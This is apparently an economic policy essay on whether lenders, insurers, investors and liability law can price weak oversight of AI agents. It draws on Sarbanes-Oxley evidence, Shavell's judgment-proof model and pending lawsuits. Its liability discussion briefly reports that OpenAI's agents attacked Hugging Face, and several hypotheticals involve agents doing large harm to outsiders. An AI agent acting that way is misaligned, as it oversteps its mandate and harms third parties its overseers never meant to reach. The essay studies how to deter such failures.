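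Insurers are more likely to cap their payments or exclude widespread failures than to hold $10 billion in reserve. Customers would then bear the remaining losses, unless their contracts make the developer responsible. Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Depending on what they cover, these indemnities could concentrate many customers' losses in one company. The prospectus also states that Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

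Insurance didn't fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The whole settlement equals about 0.1% of the company's value at its November offering.

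## Whether the price would be large enough and fall on the right risks

If lenders charged for poor AI oversight at the rate they once charged for weak financial controls, a company with a $500 million loan would pay about $1.4 million a year in extra interest. Most kinds of AI assurance cost less than that. But a company that already supervises its agents well would save much less by proving it, and few US companies have bought an auditor's opinion on their financial controls when the law didn't require it. Even a large charge would mostly reflect the company's own losses from an accident, but the worst AI accidents would cost other people far more.

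### What a deficiency would cost a borrower

The table combines two surcharges that researchers measured for material weaknesses in financial controls: 28 basis points on bank loans and about 41% on audit fees.

| | Small borrower | Middle-sized borrower | Very large borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (assumed) | $20 million | $500 million | $20 billion |
| Extra interest a year | $56,000 | $1.4 million | $56 million |
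| Normal audit fee (assumed) | $300,000 | $3 million | $30 million |
| Extra audit fee | $123,000 | $1.2 million | $12.3 million |
| Total | $179,000 | $2.6 million | $68 million |

Nobody has measured either surcharge for AI oversight, and the audit surcharge would apply only if the company's agents affected its accounts.

The cheapest form of assurance is a certificate in AI management. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Certification Cost*, a vendor's estimate, puts a first certificate at $15,000 to $60,000 for a small or medium-sized organisation and $80,000 to $200,000 or more for a large one. Examining a developer of the most advanced models costs much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough prices of $300,000 to $600,000 for its lowest level of assurance, at least $1 million for the next, and several million dollars a year for the highest.

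The cost of an auditor's opinion on financial controls is a useful benchmark for companies that use AI but don't develop it. According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from obtaining the opinion. That increase excludes the cost of the company's own work. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would double its $500,000 audit fee and add $400,000 in internal costs.

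On these figures, the middle-sized borrower could pay for a thorough examination out of the extra interest alone. The small borrower could afford a certificate but probably not an examination as demanding as an audit of financial controls. The very large borrower could afford almost any examination, but 28 basis points is probably too much to assume for it, because bond spreads barely moved when companies with credit ratings disclosed a weakness. Even the estimated 6 basis points would come to $12 million a year on $20 billion of debt.

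Shareholders could add a much larger penalty. In one study, share prices fell by an average of 1.8% after early unaudited disclosures of weak controls. If the middle-sized company's shares are worth $2 billion, a fall of that size would cost its owners $36 million. But audited disclosures hardly moved share prices in the same study, so a finance chief could not confidently budget for a $36 million loss.

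### What a clean report would save

A company with good oversight doesn't save the whole penalty by hiring an examiner. It saves only what lenders were charging it on suspicion.

Suppose lenders think that 10% of companies have deficient AI oversight but can't tell which. They would add a tenth of 28 basis points to everyone's loans, which would cost the middle-sized borrower $140,000 a year. A perfectly reliable clean report would save the borrower that much. In the earlier example of an examiner that catches only about a third of deficient companies, a clean report lowers the chance of a deficiency from 10% to about 7%, so it would save the borrower only about $40,000 a year.

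A clean report saves a company more as other companies buy reports. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies are sound, and 800 of those obtain accurate clean reports. Half of the remaining 200 companies are then deficient, so lenders would add 14 basis points to the loans of any company without a report. A sound company without one would pay an extra $700,000 a year. Voluntary assurance could therefore stay rare for years and then spread quickly if a few large lenders began to expect it.

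Few companies that are exempt from having an auditor assess their financial controls obtain an auditor's opinion voluntarily. The SEC cites research finding that at most about 7% did so between 2005 and 2011, and estimates that fewer than 6% did in 2024. Rating agencies gave companies little encouragement to get one. Two agency representatives told GAO that a voluntary opinion would raise their confidence in a company's accounts, while another said it might not affect the rating.

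Investors did seem to pay less for shares when companies disclosed less. GAO reviewed studies of companies that went public under the relaxed rules for emerging growth companies. These companies sold their shares at deeper discounts in the offering than similar companies had under the old rules, and the shares had wider gaps between buying and selling prices. The rules relaxed several requirements at once, so the missing auditor's opinion may explain only part of these differences. Still, companies apparently accepted worse terms rather than volunteer the information.

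The SEC's May 2026 proposal could provide a better test because it would make the opinion optional for some very large companies. Georgiev notes that GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with a public float of $144 billion, would become exempt because it has reported to the SEC for less than five years. Companies like this already have the records and staff they need, so they would pay less to continue than a newcomer would to start. If most of them still dropped the opinion, it would be hard to argue that capital markets reward assurance enough for it to be left voluntary.

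### What exemption saved and cost

Companies may have been right to refuse. Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) used the fact that companies with a float below $75 million could delay complying. It found that Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but imposed real costs, and on net reduced the market value of small companies.

*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) examines what small companies gained and lost by not having an auditor's opinion on their internal controls. Between 2007 and 2014, exempt companies saved a total of $388 million in audit fees. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls were effective. These companies left their weaknesses unrepaired, which lowered their combined operating performance by $719 million. Their share prices also took longer to reflect the problem, which delayed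 a $935 million fall in market value.

The $719 million is a better measure of waste than the $935 million, and it is nearly twice the savings, though companies that neglect their controls may perform badly for other reasons too. The $935 million is a delayed fall in market value, so shareholders who sold before it gained at the expense of those who bought. It would therefore be wrong to add the two figures and conclude that exemption cost more than four times what it saved.

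Shareholders in every exempt company received the savings, but only those in companies that misreported bore the costs. A voluntary system works badly in this situation because most companies correctly expect an examination to find nothing, and the managers of the others have the most reason to avoid one.

The SEC exempted more companies in 2020, mainly ones with annual revenue below $100 million, and this seems to have done less harm. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, compared companies just below the revenue threshold with companies just above it. Newly exempt companies rarely paid for the opinion voluntarily, and the study found no sign that material weaknesses or misstatements had become more common. The count of reported weaknesses is a poor test, because companies that stop looking for weaknesses will find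 fewer. The lack of an increase in misstatements is stronger evidence, though the auditors' earlier work may have kept controls sound for a while.

The evidence on whether companies fix the weaknesses they disclose is also mixed. Most larger companies that disclosed a weakness in 2008 reported none a year later, but most smaller ones, which were exempt from needing an auditor's opinion, had not fixed theirs. The auditor's opinion may have pushed the larger companies to act, or they may have been able to afford more accountants. Financial reporting seems to have improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to *SOX after Ten Years*, but research has not firmly established that the Act was the cause or that its benefits exceeded its costs.

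According to an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, supporters of the auditor's opinion expected it to get cheaper as companies moved from setting up controls to maintaining them. GAO's sample partly supports this, since fees rose by only $47,000 in the year after the $219,000 jump. AI assurance may not get cheaper in the same way, because a company that replaces the model behind its agents every few months may have to pay for much of the first examination again.

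### Harm the company never pays for

Take a company worth $1 billion whose AI agents have a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but because of limited liability the owners' expected loss is at most $10 million.

Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, analysed injurers of this kind in 1986. Lawyers call them judgment-proof, because a court can order them to pay but cannot collect the full amount. If *x* is what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the resulting chance of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, its owners want to minimise

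*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*).

Society as a whole would be better off if the company minimised *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. But the owners ignore any harm beyond the value of the company's assets. The table shows how this could affect decisions about three precautions, using invented costs and benefits.

| Precaution | Cost a year | Cut in the yearly risk | Expected harm avoided | Owners' expected saving |
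|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict agents' permissions | $2 million | 0.3 points | $30 million | $3 million |
| Independent examination and repairs | $4 million | 0.2 points | $20 million | $2 million |
| Longer testing before release | $15 million | 0.3 points | $30 million | $3 million |

All three are worth far more than they cost, but the owners gain only from restricting permissions. A perfectly informed stock market wouldn't change this, because the reduction in risk really is worth $3 million to the owners.

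A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can do better. If courts treat restricted permissions and an examination as reasonable care, a company that spends $6 million on both owes nothing after an accident. If it only restricts permissions, it spends $2 million and still expects to lose $7 million, so it will choose both. It would also want the examiner's report as evidence of reasonable care. But the victims of a careful company would get no compensation. And if courts also required longer testing, the total of $21 million would be more than the owners could save, so they would risk being found negligent.

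Small companies can easily do more damage than they could pay for. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that offer AI legal help to thousands of users at little cost. A systematic error could harm many users at once, and the company's assets might cover little of the damage. Many such companies also limit their liability in their terms of service.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether the leading AI developers could be judgment-proof too, and considers damages of around $20 billion. Anthropic's market value is about 75 times that. But most of that value is profit that investors expect in future, and an accident that led to a $20 billion claim might also destroy much of that profit. The prospect of a government bailout could further reduce the owners' expected losses.

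Trout argues that markets do most to prevent accidents in which a product harms its buyers, since buyers can go elsewhere, but too little to prevent catastrophes that hit outsiders. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer owned by the developers. If the $1 billion company had to insure the full $10 billion and the premium accurately reflected the risk, an examination that avoided $20 million of expected harm would cut the premium by about $20 million. Insurers can't yet price the risk that precisely. Trout works for the AI insurance start-up AIUC, though it did not fund the research.

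Securities filings show a similar gap between private and public harm. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at the warnings that matched 383 incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations. For 245 of the incidents, the warnings named only the company as a possible victim. Companies also failed to disclose the relevant type of risk for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. In most of these, someone else had misused the company's AI, and US law largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post.

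### The case for governing AI through markets

Supporters of market governance know that markets leave out some harms, and Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, do not claim that markets alone can protect society. They argue that insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence can direct money towards safer AI, and that these mechanisms have their own means of enforcement. A careless company pays a higher premium or loses a contract before a regulator acts. Businesses also hesitate to use AI they don't understand, so a developer that can demonstrate lower risk should win more customers.

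For this to work, investors need comparable information. Moreira Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures on matters such as training data, safety testing, and how much computing power a developer spends on safety work. They reply to three likely objections:

- **Disclosure could reveal trade secrets.** Drug companies tell investors about their trial methods and regulatory progress without giving away their formulas.
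- **Companies could exaggerate their safety work.** Funds that claim to invest ethically have had this problem because their measures are inconsistent, and common measures would make exaggeration harder.
- **Start-ups could not afford it.** The requirements should depend on a company's size.

The reply about trade secrets is convincing for most companies, but less so for AI developers. A reader of a drug trial still learns whether the drug worked, whereas Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The reply about exaggeration applies only to things that outsiders can measure. A developer can report how much computing power it spent on safety without showing that the work made its models safer.

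Exempting start-ups also conflicts with Shavell's argument, because small companies have the least to lose from a large accident. A better test would be how much harm the company's agents could do. A company with ten employees and access to thousands of customers' bank accounts may need a more thorough examination than a large manufacturer whose agents only draft emails.

Disclosure has made companies safer in some cases. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, even though the people hurt were workers rather than shareholders. They also cite a study in which AI providers reduced the differences in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those differences public. Both cases involved clear, comparable measurements of harm, and AI oversight has few of these.

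Moreira Tomei and colleagues also use the example of the 2010 BP oil spill, which cost BP $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements and reduced its market value by 55%. They credit investors with pushing the company to improve afterwards. The case also shows how much markets depend on the law, since investors cared about the damage to the Gulf of Mexico largely because BP had to pay for it. They lowered BP's value only after the oil had spilled.

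*Frontier AI Auditing* likewise says that markets can help but probably won't be enough. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't depend on business customers, who might otherwise demand an audit. Others may gain a short-term advantage by cutting corners. The paper recommends that governments require audits of the AI companies they buy from, and discusses a broader legal requirement for the most advanced systems.

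### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

Large index funds own shares in almost every listed company, so they bear some of the harm that one company does to another. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital chain or an airline, a fund that holds shares in the agent's developer probably holds shares in the victim too. The fund might therefore want the developer to take more care than the developer's profits alone would justify.

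Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including the $1 billion company in the example. An accident does $10 billion of harm, $6 billion of it to other listed companies. The company pays out everything it has, including $600 million to those other companies. The fund loses $50 million on the company itself and $270 million on the others. Longer testing would cut the yearly risk of such an accident by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $960,000 a year to the fund. The fund's 5% share of the cost is $750,000, so it would support testing that the company's other owners would reject.

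This is a real incentive, but the share price wouldn't reflect it. A share entitles its owner to part of one company's profits, so harm to other companies' profits doesn't in itself lower its price. A fund would have to act by voting or talking to managers. The $210,000 gain in the example wouldn't pay for many staff to do that, and other shareholders would get most of the benefit of the fund's work.

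A fund also has little influence over a developer that isn't listed or whose founders control the votes. The same fund owns chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that hope to cut costs with AI, so it may lose more from slower progress than it expects to gain from fewer accidents. Harm to people who own no shares, such as a voter misled by fake news, barely affects the fund.

Disclosure law doesn't help such a fund either. Georgiev notes that US rules define material information company by company, not across a portfolio. A flaw shared by 500 companies could be too small for any of them to have to report but large enough to matter to a fund that owns them all.

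### How the law makes a company pay

Liability can turn harm to outsiders into a cost for shareholders. If *q* is the chance that the law makes the company pay after an accident, the owners' expected loss is

*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *A*).

Lawsuits and legislation mostly change *q*. Meta's face recognition shows how much such a change can matter. Most users whose faces Facebook had scanned without permission lost no money, so the practice cost the company little until Illinois residents sued under a state privacy law. A court approved a $650 million settlement, and eight months later Facebook shut the feature down, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Regulators and the press had also pressured the company, so the settlement may not have been the only cause.

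The most important case for AI oversight so far is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state sued on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A state can sue over harm spread too widely for any one victim to bother suing. If the court agrees that the attack was foreseeable, later victims could find it easier to show that a developer with similar gaps was negligent. When OpenAI lists its shares, buyers will have to estimate what the case could cost.

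Four days earlier, nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Such an order could cost the companies far more than damages. But it would apply to careful and careless developers alike, so the risk of losing gives no company a reason to oversee its agents better than the others do. The nonprofits also cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, so executives may become less willing to discuss the dangers.

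The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act would raise *q* when a developer's models do unintended damage to outsiders. Suppose a developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of doing $200 million of damage to other businesses. If victims now have a 25% chance of making the developer pay, the developer's expected cost is $1 million a year. If the Act raised that chance to 90%, the expected cost would rise to $3.6 million. For the $1 billion company that might do $10 billion of harm, the same change would raise the owners' expected loss from $2.5 million to $9 million, still far below the expected harm of $100 million. The clause would therefore work best for accidents that developers can afford to pay for.

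Fines can be much larger than the extra interest lenders charge. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited AI practices. For a company with $2 billion in turnover, 7% is $140 million, which equals a century of extra interest on the $500 million loan. This fine would rarely apply to weak oversight, which isn't in itself a prohibited practice.

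Some people have proposed limiting the liability of developers that submit to an audit. This would create demand for assurance, but *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against giving developers a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified examiners. Such a shield would give developers less reason to prevent accidents, while the audit report would reassure investors. Examiners might also turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, since they usually have far less money than the developers they examine.

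### When a penalty discourages looking

A bigger penalty for disclosed deficiencies could also make companies less willing to look for them. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of having a serious gap in its AI oversight. An examination costs $200,000 and would find any gap. An unrepaired gap has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that costs the company $20 million.

If nobody penalises disclosure, the company should pay for the examination, because not looking would cost it more, an expected $300,000 a year. But if it has to disclose any gap it finds, and its lender charges it an extra $1.4 million when it does, the expected cost of looking rises to $620,000 and the company is better off not looking. Doubling the lender's charge would give it even more reason not to look.

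The example leaves out the cost of repairs and assumes that the lender charges a company no more for lacking a report. If lenders charged companies without a report almost as much as companies with a known gap, companies would no longer gain by avoiding the examination. A law requiring every company to be examined would have the same effect. Alternatively, companies could have time to make repairs before they had to disclose anything. Financial reporting already works this way: a company that finds a weak financial control in March and fixes it by summer can truthfully report effective controls at the end of the year.

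Vague warnings may also protect a company's share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have priced the risk in advance, as they should. But if a general sentence about AI is enough to reduce the reaction, a company can get some of the benefit of candid disclosure without examining its agents.

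### When investors prefer speed

Moreira Tomei and colleagues measure what a risky project is worth to an investor by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from its expected return:

*value* = *E* − *λσ*.

Suppose an investor values a project at *E* − *λσ*, where *E* is the expected return, *σ* is how widely the outcomes vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. A developer can release an agent now, with an expected return of $100 million and a *σ* of $80 million, or test it first, with an expected return of $90 million and a *σ* of $20 million. An investor with a *λ* of 0.5 values the quick release at $60 million and the tested one at $80 million. If enthusiasm about AI lowers *λ* to 0.1, the values become $92 million and $88 million, and the investor prefers the quick release.

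Moreira Tomei and colleagues expect *λ* to be low during periods of hype, when investors may underestimate both the risk and their own dislike of it. Neither version of the calculation includes harm to outsiders unless the company has to pay for it. Trout adds that AI developers are racing for market share, so one that stops to test may lose customers permanently, even if being careful would have earned it more in a calmer market.

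Carelessness can also cause delays. OpenAI had to postpone training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But a manager who delays a release to improve oversight accepts a sure loss now to avoid an accident that may never happen. Investors can also see the delay more easily than the improvement.

Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If better oversight caused a one-week delay to a product that would bring in a tenth of that revenue, it would postpone about $63 million of sales. By comparison, an extra 28 basis points on $20 billion of debt would cost $56 million over a year.
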